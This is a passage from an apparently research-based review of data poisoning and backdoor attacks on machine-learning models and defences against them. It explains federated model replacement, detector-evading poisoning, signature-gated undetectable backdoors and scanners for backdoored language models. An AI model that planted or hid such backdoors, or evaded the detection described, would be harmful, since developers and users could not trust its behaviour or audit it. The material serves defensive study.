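Real sources rarely fail independently, because many share software, a hosting company or a contractor. Suppose all hundred sources are websites running the same software, and the only danger is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a security flaw in it. The chance of at least one bad source drops from 63% to 1%, but a successful attacker now controls all hundred. The chance that more than half the sources are bad is also 1%, so a defence that relies on an honest majority loses nearly all its protection. Sharing on this scale is plausible, since most web pages with comments run on WordPress.

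Where anyone can contribute data, an attacker may not need to break into anything, because one person can register under many identities. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. A cap on each contributor's data does little to stop it. With a cap of 100 documents, an attacker needs only three accounts to submit 250. Majority votes fail too, since 1,001 fake accounts can outvote 1,000 honest contributors.

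The protection such rules give therefore depends on how hard it is to get an extra identity. Getting an email address takes almost no effort, while joining a consortium of ten hospitals requires a signed contract and probably running a real hospital. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) points out that federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without handing over their data, is meant to work with thousands or millions of users and no restrictions on who is eligible. Some systems accept anyone who runs the training software, even a modified copy.

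### The error that merged data makes unavoidable

Unlike random labelling errors, errors that an attacker chooses may not average out, however large the dataset. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner whose examples each have a probability α of coming from an attacker. The attacker can choose both the input and the label, and knows the correct rule and everything the learner has done so far. Kearns and Li proved that for almost any kind of rule, no learner that gives definite answers can guarantee an error rate below

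α / (1 − α)

however much data it has.

The proof sets up two situations that produce identical data. Suppose the company's spam filter trains on 1,000 messages, of which 900 are honest and 100 come from an attacker, so α is 10%. One-ninth of the honest mail, or 100 messages, consists of correctly labelled copies of one standard notice. The attacker sends 100 more copies with the wrong label, which is "spam" if the notice is legitimate and "not spam" if it is spam. Either way, the filter receives 100 copies with each label and can do no better than chance at choosing between them. If it chooses wrongly, it misclassifies one-ninth of ordinary mail, an error rate of 11.1%, which is 0.1/0.9. More data would not help, because a million messages in the same proportions would include 100,000 copies with each label.

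Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, considered a stronger attacker, who sees the entire training set before choosing which examples to replace. Against this attacker the limit is 2α, because the attacker can remove correct evidence as well as add false evidence. Suppose 1,000 messages all start out correctly labelled and 200 are copies of the notice. If the attacker relabels 100 of those copies, 100 are left with each label, and a filter that guesses the wrong one misclassifies 20% of its mail.

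The weaker attacker is like someone who controls a few contributors to a pool but cannot change what the others send. The stronger attacker is like an insider who can edit the finished collection, or a hacker who reads everyone's data before deciding whose to change.

When computing time is limited, the gap between the two attackers can be far larger than a factor of two. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares them for efficient algorithms, meaning those that run in a reasonable time. For an algorithm that has to work on any distribution of inputs, the attackers are roughly equivalent, because a method that withstands the weaker one can be turned into a method that withstands the stronger one, with extra error of about α. For algorithms that rely on knowing the distribution, the gap has no upper limit, provided that a standard cryptographic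 assumption holds. For example, there is a learning problem that an efficient algorithm can solve against the weaker attacker, but on which no efficient algorithm reaches 51% accuracy against a stronger attacker who corrupts a thousandth as much data. Blanc and colleagues constructed such problems for the proof, so they are not typical, but they show that a defence tested only against people who add data may fail against someone who edits it.

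The limits of α/(1 − α) and 2α apply only to learners that give one definite answer to each input. In the first example, a filter that passed the notice half the time at random would misjudge 5.6% of ordinary mail in either situation, while a filter that guessed wrong would misjudge 11.1%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that learners that randomize their answers can generally do this well, and gives the lowest error they can guarantee against each attacker. The table gives the limits, with values for α = 10% in brackets.

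| Attacker | Definite answers | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupts a random set of examples | α/(1 − α) (11.1%) | half of α/(1 − α) (5.6%) |
| Picks which examples to corrupt; learner doesn't know the input distribution | 2α (20%) | 1.5α (15%) |
| Picks which examples to corrupt; learner knows the input distribution | 2α (20%) | α (10%) |

To get from 15% to 10%, a developer needs only a large enough sample of unlabelled inputs that the attacker has not tampered with, not a full description of the input distribution. Blanc also found that the higher limits for definite answers depend on single inputs, like the notice, that make up a noticeable share of the data. When no input is that common, definite answers can do about as well as random ones.

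These figures all give the worst-case error on ordinary inputs, so they are a poor guide to backdoors, which can work at poison rates so low that the unavoidable error is negligible.

### What an attacker gains by controlling some of the parties

Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, proved a result that holds for every training method, including those designed to resist poisoning. Suppose m parties contribute data and an attacker controls k of them. The attacker wants the finished model to have some bad property, such as misclassifying one particular message. Even without an attack, the model has some chance μ of turning out that way, because the training data is a random sample. The attacker can raise that chance from μ to about

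μ^(1 − pk/m)

The number p, between 0 and 1, limits how far the attacker can change the data a controlled party sends. Formally, p is the maximum total variation distance between the distribution of the party's honest data and the distribution of what it sends under attack. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. At p = 1 the attacker can choose the data freely, while at p = 0.1 nine-tenths of the party's data can still be honest.

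If the bad outcome has a 5% chance of happening without an attack, and the attacker fully controls a tenth of the parties, the chance rises to 0.05^0.9, or about 6.7%. If the attacker fully controls half the parties, it rises to 22%.

The attack works with genuine data alone. When a party the attacker controls is due to send an example, the attacker draws a genuine one and simulates the rest of training with randomly drawn data. If the simulated model has the bad property, the party sends that example. Otherwise, the attacker draws another and tries again. An honest party could have sent any of these examples, so inspecting them one by one would not expose the attack.

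A small example shows where the formula comes from. Two parties each send one batch of data, and each batch has a 1/2 chance of being unlucky. The model fails only if both batches are unlucky, so without an attack the chance of failure is 1/4. An attacker who controls one party always sends an unlucky batch, which raises the chance of failure to 1/2. This matches the formula, since (1/4)^(1/2) = 1/2.

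This case also shows an error in an earlier version of the work. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018), in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, stated a larger effect on any chosen test example, which would change the 5% above to 14.5%. For the two parties, that larger effect would mean a 62.5% chance of failure, but an attacker who controls only one of them cannot exceed 50%. The published version gives the smaller effect.

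The theorem assumes an attacker who can draw samples from every party's data distribution, which Mahloujifar and colleagues defend as a standard worst-case assumption in cryptography. It also shows only that an attacker can amplify a risk that already exists. If the bad outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, controlling a tenth of the parties raises it to just four in a million. Honest training would almost never produce a backdoor by chance, so the theorem adds little to what other research has found about backdoors. The theorem guarantees a minimum effect, and attacks designed for a particular training method often achieve much more.

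This attack's strength depends only on the share of bad parties, k/m, so a larger pool weakens it if the number of bad parties stays the same. One bad party in ten raises a 5% risk to 6.7%, but one in a hundred raises it to only 5.2%.

### Keeping the sources separate

The limits for merged data assume that the learner cannot tell which source sent which data. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that a learner with this information can do much better. In their setting, an attacker sees all the data and can then rewrite everything that some of the sources send. If more than half the sources are honest, and all the honest ones draw their data from the same distribution, the learner's error approaches the best achievable as each source supplies more data.

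Their learner first measures the distance between each pair of sources, which is the largest difference between any candidate model's error rates on the two datasets. It keeps every source that is close to at least half of the others, then trains in the ordinary way on all the data from those sources.

Suppose five offices report mail to the spam filter, and an attacker controls two of them and labels all the supplier's mail there as spam. One candidate filter blocks everything from the supplier, so its output differs from the labels on 9%, 10% and 11% of the messages from the three honest offices, but on none from the attacker's two. If "close" means within 3 percentage points, and no other candidate separates the honest offices further, each honest office is close to two of the other four and is kept. The attacker's offices are close only to each other, so the learner drops both.

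To avoid being excluded, the attacker's offices would have to match an honest office to within 3 points on every candidate filter, which limits the harm they can do. As each office reports more mail, chance differences between the honest offices shrink, so the learner can set a tighter threshold and limit the harm further.

Merging the reports first throws this protection away. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that for any learner that merges its data, there is a case in which the error exceeds

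α / (8(1 − α))

with a probability of more than one in twenty, where α is now the share of bad sources. More data does not help. The result holds even if the attacker cannot choose which sources to control, so the guarantee for separate sources does not come from facing a weaker attacker. It comes from knowing which examples arrived together.

Honest participants gain from pooling even when some of the others are malicious. Suppose h honest sources supply n examples each. In many common settings, leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner's error exceeds the best achievable by at most about

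1/√(hn) + α/√n

The first term is the ordinary error from learning on all the honest data, and the second is the error added by the bad sources. With 100 sources of 10,000 examples each, ten of them bad, the sum is about 0.002. A model trained on only one honest source's 10,000 examples would have an error of about 1/√n, or 0.01, five times as much. Pooling also brings in rare cases that no single source has enough of, and lets unrelated accidental errors partly cancel.

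Adding sources is no substitute for adding data to each source. Increasing the number of sources from 100 to 10,000, with a tenth of them still bad, cuts the sum only from 0.002 to 0.0011, because the second term does not change. Giving each of the original 100 sources a hundred times as many examples cuts it to 0.0002. These figures come from an upper bound on the error. Konstantinov and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which shows that in the worst case an error of at least α/(8n) remains possible however many sources are added.

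Web data does not fit these conditions well. A recipe site, a programming forum and a Portuguese newspaper have different text distributions, and a learner that keeps only sources resembling most of the others would discard the unusual ones whether they were honest or not. Konstantinov and colleagues note from earlier work that when honest sources have different kinds of input, it may be possible to learn a separate model for each source robustly but not one model for all.

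The other conditions are just as hard to meet. Anyone can register more websites, so an honest majority of sites offers little protection, and a website's name does not identify who wrote a comment on it. Many sites have too few pages for a reliable comparison. The theory also does not account for computing time, and finding the worst disagreement over all possible settings of a large neural network is impractical.

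Even where the conditions hold, the guarantee covers average error, not backdoors. Hiding 250 poisoned documents among a source's 100,000 honest ones changes any model's error rate on that source's data by at most 0.25 percentage points. Honest sources of this size differ by about that much by chance, so the learner would probably trust the poisoned source.

The theory fits much better when the sources are contractors who label examples for the same project. The developer knows who they are and can assign the examples at random, so that each contractor's share comes from the same distribution. The theory also fits hospitals that treat similar patients fairly well, but a children's hospital in a group of general hospitals would look like an outlier.

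### Attacks on federated learning

Federated learning is a form of pooling in which the data stays with its owners. A server sends the current model to a random selection of participants, such as phones. Each participant trains the model on local data and sends back an update, which is the change in the model's parameters. The server averages the updates into a new joint model and repeats the process. This lets developers train on private data, such as typed messages, that people would not hand over and that differs considerably from public text.

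Federated learning gives a malicious participant more power than someone who can only supply data. The training method determines how much a poisoned example changes the model, but a federated participant sends the update itself and can make it as large as the server will accept. If the server averages 100 updates, it divides the effect of each by 100, which an attacker can cancel by making their update 100 times larger. Near the end of training, when the honest updates are small and largely offset each other, one such update can replace the joint model with the attacker's version. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement.

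The attack planted backdoors that respond to ordinary features. For example, an image classifier labelled cars with a racing stripe as birds, and a keyboard model completed certain sentences with a word the attacker had picked. One attacker taking part in one round was enough for a 100% success rate, measured as the share of inputs with the chosen feature that got the attacker's output. On a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 attackers (0.01%) achieved a rate of 50%. Attackers who could poison only their own data needed to control 400 participants for the same result.

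The privacy protection also makes attackers harder to identify. Many designs use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined update to the server, so the server cannot spot an abnormal update or trace it to its sender. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained malicious updates to look normal, and these evaded fairly sophisticated detectors that could inspect each update.

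Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that systems in real use are much harder to poison than most research implies. Published attacks often assumed that the attacker controlled up to 25% of participants, which would mean 250 million phones for a keyboard with about a billion installations. The team tested far smaller shares, using attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. The table gives the joint model's accuracy when the server simply averages all updates.

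| Task | No attack | Poisoned data from 0.1% of participants | Poisoned updates from 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. The figures support this for poisoned data but not for poisoned updates, which lowered accuracy on handwritten characters by ten points when one participant in 10,000 sent them. In a system with a billion phones, that proportion is 100,000 devices, which would be expensive to hack but perhaps not to fake.

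Their case is stronger for servers with simple protections. With robust aggregation, 1% of participants lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings, and capping the size of each update did about as well as more elaborate rules. A cap blocks the enlarged updates that model replacement depends on. Limiting how much data each participant may use also worked well against poisoned data. But according to the same paper, deployed applications used only plain averaging at the time, so these results describe what such systems could withstand if their operators added a defence.

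The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Shejwalkar and colleagues left out backdoors, so their accuracy figures do not refute Bagdasaryan and colleagues' finding that 8 participants in 80,000 were enough to plant one.

A better reason for doubt is that such a backdoor may not last. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic, and warns that a single participant's backdoor may fade as the others keep training the model. It considers several malicious participants submitting poisoned updates over many rounds a more realistic threat. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a generous standard, counting an attack as successful if the backdoor was effective after at least one round, but in their tests it usually lasted for many. Fading also matters less if the attacker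 can renew the backdoor. Federated models often keep learning after release, so a malicious participant may have many chances to do this, and fake identities increase that number.

Federated learning among a few organisations, such as banks or hospitals, carries a different risk. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoned data had no effect in that setting, even with plain averaging. They also consider poisoned updates unlikely there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They did not test this judgement about how institutions behave, and with only ten members, one compromised member would supply a tenth of the updates.

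## Can bad data be detected or traced to its source?

Developers can often find poison that looks unusual or has a wrong label, and they can sometimes find a backdoor in a finished model. Nobody has shown a reliable way to find a few hundred fluent poisoned documents in a web-scale dataset. Tracing poison to whoever supplied it works best when there are only a few suppliers and someone has already noticed the harm.

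### Quality filters and duplicates

Before pretraining a language model, developers discard most web pages. Simple rules remove pages that are very short or repetitive, and a quality classifier scores the rest by their resemblance to text the developer considers good. These filters remove a lot of accidentally bad data and would catch a document made up mostly of gibberish. They do little against poisoned text that is fluent, because the classifier scores how a page is written, not whether it is true. An article with a false claim about vaccines can have the same vocabulary, grammar and layout as an accurate one. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted, for example, only slightly lowered a page's chance of passing.

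Deduplication removes repeated text, usually by comparing fingerprints of whole pages or long passages. It reduces the effect of errors that spread by copying, such as a false sentence on 50 websites. An attacker can avoid it by rewording the text. Hu and colleagues' 500,000 poisoned documents were all different, and a language model can write such variants for little money. Comparing whole pages also misses a comment repeated on thousands of them, because the text around it differs.

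### Removing outliers

Outlier removal discards examples that look unlike the rest. The reasoning is that an example closely resembling honest data can't change the model much, so a poisoned example has to stand out.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five automatic detectors of poisoned data on linear classifiers. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the detectors. They then designed new attacks to evade all five. With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

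One detector discards points that lie far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. Six identical poisoned points defeat it, because each has five neighbours at distance zero. Deduplication would remove exact copies, but near-copies have nearly the same effect. Another detector discards examples that the trained model fits badly. Koh and colleagues evaded it by first choosing a harmful model, then looking for examples that this model fits well and that would cause training to produce it.

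Their attacker knew the honest training data, the test data and the defence, so the error rates are closer to a worst case than to a prediction of what would happen in practice. But the results show that a detector tested only on old attacks can look much safer than it is. Outlier removal is better suited to accidental errors, since unrelated mistakes don't form a cluster.

### A million false alarms

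Suppose an attacker plants 250 poisoned documents among a billion, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 0.1% of the honest documents. That produces about a million false alarms, so only one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. Reviewing each flagged document for one minute would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in four million.

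False alarms matter less if the developer deletes everything the detector flags. Losing 0.1% of a billion documents does little harm, unless most of them are in a small language or on a rare subject. The detector also doesn't need to catch every poisoned document. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not, so catching 60% of the 250 might have prevented it. The attacker could respond by planting 625 documents, so that 250 got through. But nobody has shown a detector that catches even 60% of fluent documents written to evade it.

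### Traces inside a trained classifier

A backdoor leaves clearer traces in a trained network than in the raw data. To respond to a small trigger, the network has to compute some feature that reacts strongly to it, and that feature distinguishes the poisoned examples from the clean ones. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a method that uses this difference to clean a dataset.

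The developer trains a network on the suspect data, records the features in a late layer for every image with one label, and subtracts their average. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, finds the direction in which these features vary most. Each image's score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction. The developer removes the images with the highest scores, repeats the process for every other label, and trains a new network on the remaining images.

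To see why this works, let ε be the poisoned share of one label's images, Δ the distance between the average features of the poisoned and clean images, and σ² the variance within each group. Along the line between the two averages, the total variance is about

σ² + ε(1 − ε)Δ²

If 10% of the images are poisoned and Δ is 10σ, the variance along the line between the clean and poisoned means is 10σ², well above the σ² in other directions. If only 0.1% are poisoned, it is 1.1σ², and chance variation can hide the difference. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the groups when Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the fraction of images poisoned, so the guarantee requires rarer poison to lie further from the clean data.

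The tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. Each run added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small trigger, such as a single coloured pixel. In the 16 main runs, before cleaning, the network gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of test images with the trigger. After cleaning and retraining, that share was within one percentage point of the share for a network trained only on clean data. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the runs. In the worst run it missed 57 of 250, but the share still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%.

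The method also discards many clean images, because it removes 1.5 times as many images per label as the developer thinks an attacker could have poisoned. With an estimate of 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in total, including about 7% of the clean images. Accuracy on clean test images hardly changed.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, used the same kind of internal evidence. They took the activations in the network's last hidden layer, again one label at a time, and split them into two clusters. With mislabelled digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the poisoned examples fell into a different cluster from the clean ones more than 99% of the time. The algorithm produces two clusters even when there is no poison, so the developer must still judge whether either is poisoned.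 Clean data tends to split roughly in half, while a small, well-separated cluster is suspicious. A slower check is to retrain the model without the suspicious cluster and see how the new model classifies it. If the new model classifies most of the cluster's signs labelled "speed limit" as stop signs, they are probably poisoned.

Both methods work best when the poisoned examples are mislabelled and contain an obvious trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on a clean-label attack, with 100 poisoned images among 800. The test favoured the defence by revealing the attacker's target label and letting it flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, the defence found none of the poisoned images, and at best it found about half. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also reports that poisoned and clean images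 can be hard to separate by their features when the trigger is subtle.

Spectral signatures are even harder to use on pretraining text, because it has no labels by which to group the documents and the poison rate can be extremely low. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the method to models of program code, where attacks succeeded every time at a poison rate of 1%. That is about 6,000 times the rate at which 250 documents planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' largest model.

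### Scanning a finished language model

A company that downloads a model usually has no access to its training data, so it has to check the model itself for backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, describes a scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does.

The scanner relies on backdoored models' memory of their training examples. When given only the marker that opens a user's turn, these models often reproduce such examples, and in the team's tests they reproduced poisoned ones more accurately than clean ones. The scanner collects 510 outputs this way, using different generation settings, then finds strings that recur across them and adds each one to ordinary prompts. A trigger tends to have three effects: the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the output becomes more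 predictable, and the output differs from the usual answer. The scanner ranks the strings by these effects and checks whether any of the top ten really changes the model's behaviour. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced one fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarms in a sample of 13 about one time in twenty.

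The team also ran two earlier scanners on some of the same models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the backdoor's output, detected 77% of the poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 83% for the new scanner. ICLScan detected 42%, even though the team specified what the backdoor did. The comparison with BAIT is approximate because BAIT's reported rates do not correspond to whole numbers of the models listed.

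Microsoft says the scanner needs access to the model's parameters, works best on backdoors with a fixed response, and should be used alongside other defences. The team inserted its backdoors by fine-tuning, which may make models memorise poisoned data more strongly than a few hundred poisoned documents in pretraining would. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained to respond to a prompt's meaning instead of a fixed phrase. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

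Their own method needs no memorised examples. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but cannot learn how the suspect behaves when the trigger appears. They then run both models on other prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

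On eight backdoored models, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.91, where 1 means the prompts most closely related to the backdoor came first. Random rankings scored between 0.17 and 0.31. A person still has to read the top prompts and work out what they have in common. The test was also somewhat favourable to the method, because Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included some prompts close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection would contain such prompts.

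A defender who knows which behaviour to fear can search for inputs that cause it. To test this, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Three methods that gradually adjust a prompt to bring out the behaviour never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, which get round a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Trying candidate words one at a time did better, ranking the true trigger first in 14 of 28 tests. But the team had added the trigger to the list of about 24,000 candidates, so the result shows that a defender can recognise a trigger once it is on the list. In one model, 97% of random candidates had the same effect as the trigger, so its first place was meaningless.

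Triggers based on meaning are even harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew their models' harmful behaviour and tried to find what triggered it, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor from every practical test of certain kinds. In one construction, the trainer adds a check to the finished network that treats one part of the input as a digital signature on the rest, and changes the answer only when the signature is valid. Only the trainer has the secret key needed to make valid signatures. A tester who can submit inputs but not see inside the network would have to forge a signature to find an input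 that triggers the backdoor, and cryptographers believe this would take an impractical amount of computing.

The second construction also withstands inspection of the network. It applies to a simple type of model that uses randomly chosen features. The trainer uses genuine data and the correct training procedure but secretly rigs the random numbers. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, even with full access to the parameters and the training data.

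These proofs do not directly apply to someone who only supplies data, because a supplier cannot add a signature check to the network or choose the developer's random numbers. The supplier's backdoor has to be something that ordinary training learns from examples, and those examples remain in the dataset, where the developer can look for them. The developer may still miss them, and nobody has proved that every backdoor learned from data is detectable. For a company using a model that somebody else trained, however, the proofs mean that passing a scan can't prove the model is clean.

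Hiding a backdoor can be difficult in practice, even for the person training the model. Hughes and colleagues tried to plant backdoors while keeping the model's activations on ordinary inputs close to those of the original. Excluding the 8-billion-parameter model, which the procedure badly damaged, backdoors that made answers negative still worked about 68% of the time. Backdoors that switched off refusals worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the attempt to hide them.

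### Tracing poison to a supplier

Once somebody has noticed a suspicious output, a developer can ask which training examples caused it. Influence methods estimate this from gradients. At several checkpoints saved during training, the developer computes the gradient g of a training example and the gradient h that the suspicious output would have if it were a training example. The influence score is

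sum over checkpoints of step size × (g·h)

A positive score means training on the example made the suspicious output more likely. Geiping and colleagues' attack depends on the same product, so an influence method measures something the attack needs. Some versions divide the product by the lengths of g and h, so that only their directions count. This helps because a network that has already learned the poison produces only small gradients for it.

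*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach from single examples to the owners who supply them, such as hospitals training a joint model. It scores each owner by averaging the highest influence scores among that owner's examples, typically the top 32, because an average over all the owner's data would hide a small amount of poisoned data.

An alternative is to approximately remove the effect of one owner's data from the model and check whether the suspicious output disappears. This can fail if two owners supply the same poison, because removing the effect of either one's data leaves the other's in place. The table shows the share of malicious owners each approach identified on CIFAR-10 with ten owners, with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

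| Attack | UTrace, one malicious owner | UTrace, four | Forgetting, one malicious owner | Forgetting, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger, wrong labels | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong labels for one subgroup | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Gradient matching, correct labels | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Backdoor, correct labels | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

Neither method is better in every case. In the first row, the forgetting method's actual false-alarm rate with one malicious owner was 2.5%, well above the target. Rose and colleagues also designed attacks against the forgetting method. With one malicious owner, one of these attacks cut its detection rate to below 1%, while UTrace still identified 99.8%. Both methods did badly when several owners supplied correctly labelled poison.

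Ranking owners by UTrace score can be more useful than these rates suggest. For the gradient-matching attack, the top-ranked owner was always malicious, even when no score crossed the threshold. A top ranking is a good reason to inspect an owner's data, but not enough to accuse the owner. Tracing to owners also avoids most of the base-rate problem. If one owner in ten is malicious and the true false-alarm rate is 0.1%, fewer than one investigation in a hundred would lead to a false accusation.

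Much of the running time in this setting comes from protecting privacy, because the owners train on encrypted shares of their data so that no server sees the originals. For CIFAR-10, preparing the records for UTrace took 374 hours if the servers followed the rules and 1,372 hours with protection against servers that might not. The forgetting method took 696 and 2,734 hours, respectively. After this preparation, tracing one output with UTrace took between 44 seconds and about four minutes on a local network, but up to six hours over a simulated long-distance connection.

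Tracing without encryption takes less computation, but a language model's pretraining set can contain billions of documents, and computing or storing a gradient for each at several checkpoints would still require a lot of computation or storage. If a scanner has already recovered the trigger, searching the training text for it is much easier. This search doesn't work for Betley and colleagues' inductive backdoors, whose triggers never appear in the training data.

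### Repairing the model

The most reliable fix is to delete the bad data and retrain the model from scratch. Tran and colleagues' results suggest that deleting only part of the bad data is sometimes enough. But retraining a large language model is extremely expensive, and it may be impossible for a developer who has only a downloaded checkpoint.

Repairing the existing model takes less computing than retraining from scratch. Fine-tuning on examples that contradict the backdoor worked well for Souly and colleagues, who knew what their backdoor did. Training against the wrong inputs can backfire. In a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues, adversarial training meant to remove bad behaviour made backdoors harder to detect.

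Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor occupies only a few of them. Removing half the attention heads, one type of component, cut the average success rate of backdoors that switched off refusals from about 21% to 10%, but it also reduced scores on a general knowledge test to about three-quarters of their original level. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers were harder to remove. With 90% of the network removed, they became more active while general ability collapsed. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) proposes a method that requires a clean model. It compares the poisoned model's parameters with the clean model's, then resets and retrains only selected parts of the poisoned model, mainly in the early layers.

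### Records, standards and law

A provenance record can make both tracing and repair much simpler. A supplier computes a hash of each file and signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the contents are true or that the supplier was honest. If a contractor deliberately mislabeled 200 messages and signed the file, the signature would still be valid, and someone who stole the contractor's key could sign poisoned data.

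Dataset documentation records what a signature does not, such as who collected the data, when, how and why. It is only as reliable as the people who write it. But good records let a developer remove everything from a supplier who turns out to be malicious, without identifying each bad example. They can also reveal risks that no inspection of the text would, for example by showing which model generated a list of numbers. Recording which website a text came from helps less, since strangers may have written the comments there.

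Official guidance recommends such records but does not treat them as sufficient. Vassilev and colleagues' voluntary taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes data cleaning, trigger reconstruction and model inspection as partial defences. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, which is also advisory. It recommends using reliable sources, tracking provenance, detecting changes with hashes, and digitally signing dataset revisions.

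The European Union's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 10 requires developers to manage their training data, including its origin, preparation and possible biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and security, including measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning where appropriate. Neither article requires a particular detector or sets a maximum share of poisoned data.

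The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the current text of the Act may give later dates.

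## Can training be made to tolerate bad data?

A developer can limit the effect of bad examples without finding out which ones they are. For small image classifiers, some training methods come with a proof that a stated number of poisoned examples cannot change a given answer. This protection lowers accuracy, increases computing time, or does both, and it is weakest when the clean data is varied, as web text is.

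### From averages to medians and Krum

Suppose five participants in federated learning each send the change they want in one parameter. Four honest participants send 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an attacker sends 100. The average is 22, although the honest average is 2.5, and the attacker could have produced any other average by sending a different number. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that weighting the participants differently does not help, as long as the attacker's weight is not zero. ("Byzantine" is a computing term for participants that may behave in any way at all.)

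The median of the five numbers is 3. As long as most participants are honest, the median stays within the range of the honest numbers. Another option is clipping, which caps the size of each number. With a cap of 5, the attacker's 100 becomes 5 and the average is 3.

An aggregated update can fall within the range of the honest values and still move a parameter in the wrong direction. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives the example of three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose average is 0.1. If two attackers send −4 and −2, the median of all five values is −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest average.

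A real update contains a value for every parameter. A server can take the median of each parameter separately, or it can use the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Each update pulls that point towards itself with the same strength however far away it is, so an attacker gains nothing by making an update more extreme. Clipping a whole update shortens it without changing its direction.

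Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule that selects a single update with many others nearby. With n participants, of whom at most f are attackers, Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest score. It ignores more distant updates because, if they counted, one attacker could send an enormous update that drags the overall average far away, and an accomplice could then send exactly that average and be selected. Among the five numbers above, 2 and 3 both score 2, 1 and 4 both score 5, and the attacker's 100 scores more than 18,000. Krum breaks the tie by the participants' order and returns 2.

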